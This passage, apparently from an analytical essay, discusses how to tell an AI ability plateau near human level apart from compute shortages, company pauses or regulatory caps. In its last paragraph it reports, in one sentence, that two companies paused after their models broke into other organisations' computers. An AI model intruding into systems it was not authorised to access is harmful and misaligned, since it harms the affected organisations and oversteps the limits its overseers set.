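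The shortage and the plateau look similar when ability is plotted against time, since ability grows twofold in one case and 1.6-fold in the other. But ability falls short of what the effort should have produced only in the plateau.

In practice, effort is hard to measure. Chips cost more during a shortage, so each gain in ability costs more money even if it takes no more computing. Researchers therefore need to count the computing itself, but leading companies often keep that figure secret. Effective compute also includes gains from better algorithms, which researchers estimate by how much less computing a system needs to reach a given ability. If no system gets past human level, they can't measure those gains above it, and a plateau may look like a shortage of new algorithms.

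Comparing abilities would help distinguish a plateau at human level from a shortage of chips or power. A shortage should slow progress both in mathematics, where AI has passed most people, and in robots' dexterity, which is still below human level on most tasks. A plateau would slow mathematics, but dexterity would keep improving at its old rate until robots came close to people. Comparing companies would help distinguish a plateau from a pause by one company. If one company pauses, its rivals can continue past the level it had reached, whereas a plateau would slow each company at about the same ability, even if they got there years apart.

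Regulation could produce the same bunching. Genewein and colleagues discuss rules that require a licence above a certain amount of training compute, and proposals to cap what AI systems can do. Companies might all stay just below a compute limit, but their models would keep improving as algorithms did. A cap on ability would be harder to distinguish from a plateau, because companies would have little reason to show that they could exceed it.

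Pauses may also become more likely as AI passes human experts. Both companies paused after their models had broken into other organisations' computers, and a model that hacks better than most professionals gives its developer more reason to stop than a weaker one. Progress could therefore slow near the top of the human range because people chose to be careful, even if further gains took no more effort than before. The first large models trained after a pause would help to show whether this was the cause. If they were about as capable as expected from the earlier relation between computing and ability, the pause would only have delayed them.
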